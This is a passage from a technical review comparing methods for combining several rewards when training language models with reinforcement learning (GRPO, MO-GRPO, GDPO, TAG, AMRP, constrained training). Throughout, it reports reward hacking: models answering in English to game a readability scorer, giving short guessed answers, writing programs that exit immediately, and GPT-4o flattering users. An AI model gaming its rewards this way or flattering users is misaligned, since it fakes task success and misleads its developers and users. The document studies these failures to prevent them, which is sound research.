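| Sarashina, groups of 2 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.75 |
| Sarashina, groups of 4 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| Sarashina, groups of 6 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
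| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.59 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.89 |

Larger groups made GRPO's over-optimisation worse, perhaps because they are more likely to contain a translation with an extreme readability score. MO-GRPO was stable at all three group sizes. It is very cautious with groups of two, because each standardised score can only be +1 or −1 and the model learns only when one translation beats the other on both objectives.

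On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO did no visible harm, so balancing had little to correct. Llama3-8B-Instruct may have been answering in English much of the time even before training, since its average accuracy (0.59) and readability (0.89) were closer to the scores of the English answer (0.57 and 0.99) than to those of the Japanese one (0.69 and 0.40). MO-GRPO raised its accuracy a little and left its readability at 0.89. If the model was already answering in English, balancing prevented further drift but did not remove the existing fault.

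Part of the explanation is that MO-GRPO doesn't penalise the English answer. In the earlier group of one English answer and three identical Japanese ones, the English answer's standardised readability score is as far above the group mean as its standardised accuracy score is below it. The two scores cancel for each answer, so all four advantages are zero.

Now let the Japanese translations differ, with accuracy scores of 0.65, 0.69 and 0.73 and readability scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. GRPO gives the English answer an advantage of +1.73 and the most accurate Japanese translation −0.63. MO-GRPO gives them +0.20 and +0.42, so the English answer is still reinforced, but less than the best Japanese translation. Standardising limits the damage because no standardised score in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73, however wrong the readability formula is. The English answer receives a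 negative advantage only if its accuracy is further below the group mean, in standard deviations, than its readability is above it.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the translation experiments. In a companion experiment on English–Chinese translation, which also tested a penalty, it judged MO-GRPO's translations better than those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, along with their theorems' assumption of very large groups.

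They also tested whether the standardising has to happen within each group. They estimated each objective's mean and standard deviation once, on WMT data from 2021, and kept those values fixed throughout training. This also prevented the reward hacking, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that giving each objective a reasonable scale is what matters, so a developer could get much of the benefit by scaling each objective with well-chosen constants.

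Fixed constants require a measuring run beforehand, and they can be wrong for a different kind of text. Llama's average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, so ordinary news translations could score poorly against a mean fixed in advance. Fixed constants also don't cap outliers. Readability varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as accuracy in Llama's WMT translations. Dividing the scores by spreads in that ratio would still leave the English answer ahead of the Japanese one, because its gain in readability is nearly five times its loss in accuracy.

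### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA arrived at almost the same method from a different starting point. They were concerned that simply adding the rewards loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored by two right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO computes the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer satisfies both objectives only in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, extends the argument to continuous rewards.

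GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) standardises each objective's scores within their group and adds the results, as MO-GRPO does. It then standardises the sums across the batch of prompts. This second step keeps the size of the update from growing as the developer adds objectives, and without it some training runs failed to converge. GDPO also lets the developer multiply each objective's standardised scores by a weight.

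GDPO adds less information than Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest. They state that it would give non-zero advantages to three answers that each have a total reward of 1, two satisfying only the first objective and one only the second. With equal weights the advantages are zero, because each answer's two standardised rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel as they did for the English and Japanese answers.

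GDPO does help when one objective is satisfied less often than the other. For example, a model might give four answers to a maths problem, of which one is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is long and wrong. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. Before the batch step, GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct answer and +0.42 to each of the short ones, because a success that is rarer within the group gets a higher normalised score.

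The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learned to call external tools in a prescribed format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation gave 29.3 per cent accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so this difference in scale may partly explain the formatting failure.

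The maths task rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO left fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, and was more accurate in 10 and tied in one. Sometimes both objectives improved together. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, GDPO raised DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent and cut its share of overlong answers from 67.5 to 2.3 per cent.

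On AIME, a harder competition, all three models ended less accurate than they began. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 56.9 per cent with GDPO and to 54.6 per cent with GRPO. In the training curves for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached a full score for length within about 100 steps. Accuracy dropped during those steps, then recovered better with GDPO.

Ichihara and colleagues tested only two objectives at a time on language tasks, whereas GDPO's coding experiment rewarded answers for three: passing the tests, staying short and avoiding crashes. On the CodeContests benchmark, GDPO and GRPO both passed 65.6 per cent of test cases, but GDPO reduced overlong answers from 19.3 to 15.8 per cent and crashes from 3.9 to 2.5 per cent.

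GDPO did less well in an outside test. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on accuracy, format and length with equal weights. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 55.9 per cent before training, 37.5 after GRPO and 52.5 after GDPO. GDPO avoided most of the accuracy loss seen with GRPO, and correct format rose from 26 to 86 per cent, but the model was still slightly worse at maths than before training.

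Results from image generation favour balancing more clearly. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training the model FLUX.1-dev only on faithfulness to the prompt lowered its human-preference score, and vice versa. GDPO raised both, and it improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps.

### When equal influence is the wrong amount

GRPO's magnification of small differences now applies to each objective separately, so accuracy scores of 0.690, 0.691, 0.692 and 0.693 can cancel a real gain in readability. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, when noise is present, the minimum variance of GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* notes that right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid the problem. In a group of four, their standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever some answers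 are right and others wrong. BLEURT and readability scores are continuous, so they are exposed to it. Dividing by a fixed scale avoids the problem because the divisor doesn't shrink when the answers score alike.

An objective can also keep its full influence after the model has nearly mastered it. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average fraction of the possible score that the model already earns and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With γ = 1, a format objective with s = 0.95 keeps 5 per cent of its weight, and a correctness objective with s = 0.3 keeps 70 per cent. Their method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, with one training run for each configuration. They acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove that improvement is possible. An objective with a faulty scorer that never gives high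 marks would keep nearly all of its weight.

Other methods adjust the weights during training. *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) sets them according to each objective's progress so far. For advertising texts with a character limit, this raised overall scores and reduced violations compared with GRPO. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to objectives that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy reached 57.2 per cent when they combined this with GDPO and 60.7 per cent with ordinary GRPO, both above the untrained model. In that experiment, adjusting the weights of a plain sum worked better than standardising each objective, but only about 70 per cent of the answers had the correct format, down from 94 per cent under plain GRPO.

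### Staying near the starting model

Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with two conflicting objectives. One was RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that tends to score longer answers higher. The other gave full marks to answers within 10 per cent of a reference answer's length, and fewer the further they were from that range. Each cell in the table gives the reward model's score, then the length score.

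| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.55 / 0.42 | 5.81 / 0.36 | 6.24 / 0.34 | 5.51 / 0.44 |
| Llama | 5.26 / 0.42 | 5.56 / 0.37 | 5.90 / 0.34 | 5.28 / 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the reward model's score and lowered the length score. MO-GRPO hardly changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues argue that MO-GRPO's result is the right one, because the model should stay close to where it started if both objectives matter and they conflict.

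That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid harm. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so part of GRPO's gain may come from longer answers rather than better ones. But the result is weak evidence that balancing helps a model learn, because the untrained model did just as well. There was also plenty of room to improve. A single answer with a length score of 0.42 is either about 2.6 times as long as the reference or less than two fifths as long. A model could in principle move closer to the reference length and also write better answers.

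The experiment measured only the two rewards, so it can't show which version people would prefer. MO-GRPO doesn't always leave scores unchanged, since it raised both of Sarashina's scores in translation. It learns from answers that are above average on both objectives, and such answers may have been rare on AlpacaFarm. If they were, whether leaving the scores unchanged was a success depends on how much length the developer would have traded for quality, and MO-GRPO assumes the two are equally important.

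Ichihara and colleagues accept that equal weights suit only objectives of equal importance. They say that safety and style should not count equally, nor should scorers of unequal reliability, but they leave the choice of weights to future work. Adjusting the weights may not be enough. When Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the weight of the length objective, the share of overlong answers from DeepSeek-R1-7B barely changed, and only cutting the weight to a quarter had a clear effect. Li, Woo and colleagues report that MO-GRPO itself collapses when a secondary objective is easier to satisfy than the main one.

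## The case for ranking the objectives

MO-GRPO gives every objective the same influence on training. Supporters of ranking object that equal influence still favours whichever objective is easiest to satisfy. A model can answer any maths problem briefly but only some correctly. If brevity and correctness earn equal credit, the surest way to raise the total is to write short answers and stop trying to solve the problem. Ranking puts one objective first and gives credit for the others only when an answer satisfies the first.

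Li, Woo and colleagues make the most detailed case for ranking the objectives. They call the most important objective primary and the rest auxiliary. In the Japanese example, part of the problem was a readability formula that could not recognise English. But Li and colleagues argue that adding rewards together can ruin the primary objective even when every scorer is accurate.

### A hard objective and an easy one

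Their argument rests on a simplified model of training, with one prompt and two right-or-wrong rewards. Let the primary objective be a correct answer and the auxiliary one a short answer. The policy chooses between two actions, which amount to solving the problem and guessing. (A third action earns nothing, and training soon abandons it.)

The compatibility η is the chance that an answer is both correct and short. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that solving gives a correct long answer when it does not give a correct short one.

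| Outcome | Chance when guessing | Chance when solving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | η | η |
| Short only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Write f(1,0) for the total reward of an answer that is correct but long, f(0,1) for one that is short but wrong, and so on. A symmetric aggregation treats the objectives alike, so f(1,0) = f(0,1). The expected reward of guessing minus that of solving is then

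(1 − η)f(0,1) − (1 − η)ρ f(1,0) − (1 − η)(1 − ρ)f(0,0) = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

The term for correct short answers cancels because both actions produce them equally often. The remainder is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and satisfying one objective earns more reward than satisfying none.

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum of the rewards, guessing earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01, a gap of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. But solving is correct 91 per cent of the time and guessing only 10 per cent, so a policy that switches from solving to guessing raises its measured reward by 0.09 while its accuracy falls by 81 percentage points.

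Li and colleagues prove that GRPO learns to exploit this gap from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. If η and ρ are below 1 and each group has at least two answers, the probability of guessing approaches 1. The theorem covers every symmetric rule that gives more reward for satisfying one objective than for satisfying none, and never reduces the reward for satisfying another. The proof uses the fact that raising one answer's reward, with the rest of the group fixed, never lowers that answer's advantage. It also extends to Dr. GRPO.

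The theorem replaces each random update with its average, leaves out the KL term, and gives no upper limit on how long the change takes. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45 per cent chance of solving and a 5 per cent chance of guessing. Solving became more common at first, and the policy needed about 10,000 GRPO updates before it guessed 99 per cent of the time.

Whether this outcome is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the true values of correctness and brevity are w_P and w_A, solving is better than guessing only when ρw_P exceeds w_A. A developer who values a short wrong answer as much as a long correct one has no reason to object to the guesses. The case for ranking therefore starts from the premise that one objective matters more.

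The model also assumes that solving is no better than guessing at producing short correct answers. If solving produced them in more than about 18 per cent of cases, while guessing stayed at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.9, solving would earn the higher total. So the theorem doesn't settle what happens in a real language model that can learn to reason concisely.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which starts by choosing which objective to put first, called the anchor. It trains a separate copy of the model on each objective alone for 300 steps, measures how far each copy has moved from the original, and picks the objective whose copy moved least. The reasoning is that an exploit is usually something the original model almost never does, so an objective that rewards one will move the model far from the original.

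The measure is the KL divergence per token, computed on text that the trained copy writes. The original model's text would hardly ever contain the new behaviour, so a comparison on that text could miss it. In the main experiments, the copies trained on auxiliary objectives moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, and TAG always chose correctness. When the divergence was computed on the original model's text instead, the order was wrong for Qwen3-4B, with brevity at 0.15 and correctness at 0.68.

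This test can fail when the exploit is already common. In the simplified model, a fully trained copy's divergence is −log p, where p is the original probability of the behaviour it adopts. If the original model guesses 20 per cent of the time and solves 5 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.6 for guessing and 3.0 for solving, so TAG would put brevity first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that an objective matches what the developer wants. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the test.

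TAG then withholds credit for the other objectives from any answer that fails the anchor. With correctness R_P as the anchor and one auxiliary objective R_A, the reward is

R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for satisfying both. The experiments use λ = 1.

| Answer | Plain sum | Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
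| Short only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer now gets the lowest possible reward, so GRPO can never give it a positive advantage. In the earlier example, the average reward is 0.505 for solving and 0.10 for guessing. A second theorem shows that, if correctness is the anchor, the probability of solving approaches 1 for every λ > 0, provided that η < 1 and ρ > 0.

Both theorems assume right-or-wrong rewards, and the gate is much weaker when the anchor is a continuous score. If the BLEURT accuracy score were the anchor in the Japanese example, with λ = 1, the English answer would score 0.57 × 1.99 / 2 = 0.57 and the proper translation 0.69 × 1.40 / 2 = 0.48. The English answer would score higher unless λ were below about 0.42. Ranking would need a pass-or-fail condition here, such as a minimum accuracy or a language check like WALAR's.

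### Tests on mathematics and code

In the main maths experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard problems, with at most 512 tokens per answer. The models received one auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens and another for a negative final answer, although only about 5 per cent of the problems have one. Li and colleagues chose the second reward to imitate a flaw in a grader.

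The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers was correct. "Constrained" means a version of the Lagrange-multiplier method described below. The "both required" rule gives credit only for satisfying both objectives.

| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
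| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constrained | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with four attempts was 0.581 under TAG and 0.220 under the equal sum. The equal sum taught it to write a nine-token template containing a guessed number. The model trained on the equal sum scored 0.207 on a single attempt, so three more attempts hardly helped. After training with TAG, answers averaged 175 tokens, 44 per cent fewer than after training on correctness alone.

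The untrained models score so low partly because of the token limit. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 497 tokens before training, so most of them were probably cut off. A model that only guesses can therefore beat the untrained one, which makes a model trained on correctness alone a better baseline.

The guessing model, trained on the equal sum of brevity and single-attempt accuracy, scored higher on that sum than the model trained with TAG (1.21 against 1.14 for Qwen3-4B). The optimiser had found the better policy for the reward it received, as the simplified model predicts.

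The poor results of the "both required" rule show that giving no credit for short wrong answers isn't enough. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were both correct and short, and a lucky guess was an easy way to produce one. TAG also gives half credit for a correct long answer, which keeps the model working on the problem.

TAG didn't confine brevity to correct answers. After training with it, 39 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short and wrong, although such answers received no reward. The model may have learned to be brief before it learned when brevity would lead to a wrong answer. On two Llama models, the brevity reward lowered single-attempt accuracy under TAG from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. A few symmetric rules kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 on the same task, so ranking had a much smaller advantage there.

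In the code experiments, the primary objective was to pass every test. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs did. The other was for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table again gives pass@4.

| Reward used in training | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
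| None (untrained) | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| TAG | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

With the 3-millisecond reward, the models trained on the equal sum mostly wrote programs that exit immediately. TAG stayed close to correctness-only training throughout, and with the 60-millisecond reward its programs also ran 11 to 14 per cent faster. The test set had only 185 problems, so the small differences between TAG and correctness-only training mean little.

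The collapse can also come late. When Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the equal sum with the negative-answer reward, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044, so a developer who monitored only the first half would not have seen the problem.

### Why a small weight is not enough

A weighted sum of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and brevity only decides between answers that are equally correct. But in the negative-answer experiment, this weighting prevented collapse in Qwen3-4B and not in Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for TAG.

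The problem arises in groups where no answer is correct. Suppose one answer in eight is short and all eight are wrong. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get zero. As with penalties, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the reward, so the short answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the weight is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001. On hard prompts, the weight therefore has no effect, and the update depends only on brevity. TAG gives all eight answers a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

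Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before the simplified model ends up guessing. They set η to 0 and used groups of eight.

| Primary success rate ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, 85% solving at the start | GRPO, 60% guessing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

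At ρ = 0.2, GRPO ended up guessing from both starting points, even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary weight. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for most prompts can still fail on the rest.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small, and any weight ratio below ρ is safe in the model. Combining Dr. GRPO with a small auxiliary weight may therefore be a simpler remedy than TAG. Li and colleagues report results for Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, under which it collapsed in most settings.

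A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the equal sum still collapsed on both Qwen models, and with a coefficient of 1 the models hardly learned anything.

### Unequal scale and unequal difficulty

MO-GRPO prevented the drift into English in translation, but it collapsed in nearly all of Li and colleagues' maths and code tests. In translation, the objectives differed in scale, because readability scores varied about three times as much as accuracy scores. In maths, correctness and brevity were both scored 0 or 1, but they differed in difficulty, because the model could always give a brief answer but not always a correct one.

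Dividing by the standard deviation corrects a difference in scale. It works in translation because almost every group contains better and worse translations, which gives MO-GRPO some variation in accuracy to enlarge. But it can't create variation. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 7 per cent of the maths problems correctly before training. At that rate, at least 57 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so correctness has no influence on training from those groups.

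Even a correct answer in the group may not be enough, for example when the group has one long correct answer, four short wrong ones and three long wrong ones.

| Answer | Equal sum | MO-GRPO | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long (one) | +0.77 | +1.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong and short (four) | +0.77 | +0.62 | −0.38 |
| Wrong and long (three) | −1.29 | −1.38 | −0.38 |

MO-GRPO gives the correct answer a larger advantage than the equal sum does, but it still reinforces the four short wrong answers. Their advantages add up to 2.49, more than the correct answer's 1.65. The next group will probably contain more guesses, which always meet the objective of being short.

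The theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because it never forms a single total reward. In numerical calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, starting from 45 per cent solving, MO-GRPO ended up guessing when η was 0.1 but kept solving when η was 0.2. The threshold near a policy that always solves was 0.18, and it rose to 0.49 at ρ = 0.8. Standardising can therefore protect a primary objective that the model usually achieves and that rarely conflicts with the others.

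This also helps reconcile the maths results for GDPO with those of Li and colleagues. GDPO's tests allowed 4,000 tokens per answer, and some of its models could already solve many of the problems. Li and colleagues set the brevity limit at 200 tokens, whereas models trained on correctness alone used more than 300. They also left the KL term out of their MO-GRPO runs, while Ichihara and colleagues kept it in theirs.

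### Adaptive weights

Supporters of balancing can reply that the weights should adjust to difficulty during training. Yuan and colleagues observed the same failure as Li and colleagues but kept every objective in the sum. In their maths experiment, an answer could earn one point each for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because format and length together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. The length reward discouraged only answers above 2,800 tokens, but the answers still became much shorter.

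Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), is the one from the previous section that favours objectives that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. It computes one signal for each of these conditions from running averages of the objective's scores:

- Shortfall: S = softplus(5 × (average of all − own average)).
- Volatility: V = 1 + standard deviation / own average.
- Progress: P = softplus(−5 × recent change).

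Here softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and rises with x. The constants are those used for the maths task. Each objective's weight is proportional to S × V × P, and the weights average 1.

For instance, if accuracy averages 0.3 and format and length average 0.9 each, with no recent change, AMRP gives accuracy a weight of about 2.60 and the other two 0.20 each. If each objective is scored 0 or 1, a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.60, and a wrong answer that satisfies both earns 0.40. With equal weights of 1, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer 2.

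AMRP also improved results outside mathematics. In question answering with citations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average correctness was 37.4 per cent with fixed equal weights and 65.7 per cent with AMRP, and its citation score rose from 81.0 to 85.4. The method is meant to prevent failures such as an answer that cited a document naming the right person, Rob Davies, but described a government department instead of naming him. In open-ended chat, where the objectives tended to rise together, AMRP improved the overall score by only about half a point.

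The ablations are less convincing. Removing the progress signal lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but that signal can hardly change the weights. If an objective's score rises by 0.1 in one batch, its running average rises by only 0.01 and its weight falls by less than 4 per cent. The main results come from single runs, and one of the three benchmarks has only 30 different problems, so part of the difference may be chance.

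AMRP's success in mathematics also depends on an unstated ranking of the objectives. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy, format and length averaged 75.4 with fixed equal weights and 66.8 with AMRP. AMRP is better only if its gain in accuracy is worth more than its losses in format and length. That is a reasonable view, but it is also the premise Li and colleagues start from.

AMRP raises an objective's weight when the model scores low on it, even if the objective is a bad one. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was correct 6.8 per cent of the time and gave a negative answer 0.7 per cent of the time. With the settings above, AMRP would initially give the faulty negative-answer reward about three times the weight of correctness. TAG would give that reward no credit unless the answer was correct. Li and colleagues did not include AMRP among their baselines.

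### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained training puts an objective first by setting a target for it. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate d, and training maximises the other rewards while trying to keep the measured rate c at or below d. It uses the subtracted penalty from before, but replaces the fixed P with a value λ that it adjusts after each update:

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(c − d)).

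The penalty λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and κ sets how fast it changes. This λ is unrelated to the one in TAG. The developer chooses how many failures are acceptable, and training searches for the penalty that keeps failures to that level. If the penalty were fixed, the developer would set its size and find out afterwards how many failures remain.

In the Japanese example, the English answer led by 0.47. If 11 per cent of answers are in English, the target is 1 per cent and κ is 1, the multiplier grows by 0.1 per update and reaches 0.5 after five updates, which is enough to outweigh that lead. The developer doesn't have to know the margin. But if English then disappears, the multiplier shrinks by 0.01 per update. After four more updates it falls to 0.46, and an English answer would score higher again. A multiplier can therefore let a failure return for a while, whereas a large enough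 fixed penalty stays in place.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a related objection. The usual guarantees for multipliers hold only for an average over the policies produced during training, and averaging a large model's parameters is impractical. The paper instead proposes a fixed penalty weight that applies only while the average cost is above the threshold.

Researchers first used multipliers in language-model training mainly to avoid choosing weights by hand. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and used a multiplier to balance the two scores. They compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and found that weights that were too high or too low over-optimised one objective at the other's expense. They constrained the average harm rather than the harm of each answer, because reinforcement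 learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. A few harmful answers can therefore remain even when the constraint is met.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop each reward from rising too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. For each reward they looked for the "proxy point", the score beyond which other measures of quality began to fall. Some of their methods then held each reward at its proxy point. These methods address over-optimisation directly, unlike TAG, where a gated reward can still rise past the point of being useful.

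Finding the proxy points requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic metrics instead of human ratings. They found that the best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from those for each reward alone, so a developer can't just calibrate each scorer separately.

Developers can also combine constraints with weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the soft objectives fixed weights and each hard requirement its own multiplier. When training a translation model, a developer could assign weights to accuracy and readability and set a limit on the share of answers in the wrong language.

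The constrained baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments is a weak test of this idea because it set a minimum on the auxiliary objective, whereas a developer who puts correctness first would set one on correctness. The baseline required at least half of all answers to be short in one setting and negative in the other. When only about 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative, no accurate model can meet the second requirement.

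The brevity runs are more informative. Once more than half of the answers were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Both Qwen models still ended up guessing, perhaps because by the time the multiplier reached zero they produced too few worked solutions for training to reinforce. The same method kept accuracy above 0.6 on both Llama models, close to TAG's results there.

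### GPT-4o and the added reward signals

A new reward can weaken an existing safeguard even if nobody changes the safeguard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

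The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

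In a plain sum, every unrelated reward that a developer adds reduces the primary reward's influence, unless the primary reward's weight rises to compensate.

The case only partly supports ranking. OpenAI identified one signal as primary and attributed the failure partly to that signal's loss of influence, which is the danger Li and colleagues describe. But it published no experiment separating the new reward from the other changes, and it didn't explain how it combines its signals. It didn't announce a gate either, but it promised broader testing and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Before the release, offline evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and no deployment evaluation had measured sycophancy.

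## Experiments that compare the remedies directly

Ichihara and colleagues point out that a developer could keep ordinary GRPO and patch the reward instead of using their method, MO-GRPO. They tested this on English–Chinese translation, training the same model under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO, with and without a penalty for answering in the wrong language.

### English to Chinese

The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had drifted into English in the Japanese experiment. One objective was again BLEURT, which measures accuracy, and the other was TRank, a model that scores readability in several languages. TRank gives harder texts higher scores, so training used the negative of its score.

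The penalty relied on langdetect, a program that identifies a text's language. Any translation that langdetect classified as non-Chinese got a TRank score of 10, while the untrained model's translations averaged −2.44. This sets a floor only for readability, because the penalised translation keeps its accuracy score.

GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

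| Method | Non-Chinese, no penalty | Non-Chinese, penalty | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, penalty | BLEURT, no penalty | BLEURT, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

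Either remedy alone recovered nearly all of the lost win rate. Using both, by replacing plain GRPO with MO-GRPO and adding the penalty, raised the win rate by 40.8 points. The penalty alone raised it by 38.3 points, and balancing alone by 38.5. The penalty was as necessary for Dr. GRPO as for GRPO.

The penalty was better at preventing outputs that were not in Chinese. The percentages are the number of Chinese outputs divided by 851, the number of reference translations that langdetect recognises as Chinese. GRPO with the penalty produced about 10 fewer Chinese outputs than that, and MO-GRPO without the penalty produced about 48 fewer. Their win rates were almost equal, so MO-GRPO probably did slightly better on the sentences it did translate into Chinese.

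Part of each win rate comes from using the right language. Suppose a model matched the untrained one except that it always answered in Chinese. If the judge always preferred Chinese and otherwise split its votes evenly, that model would win 14.7 per cent of comparisons outright and half of the rest, or about 57 per cent in total. The best models scored well above this, so their Chinese translations probably improved too.

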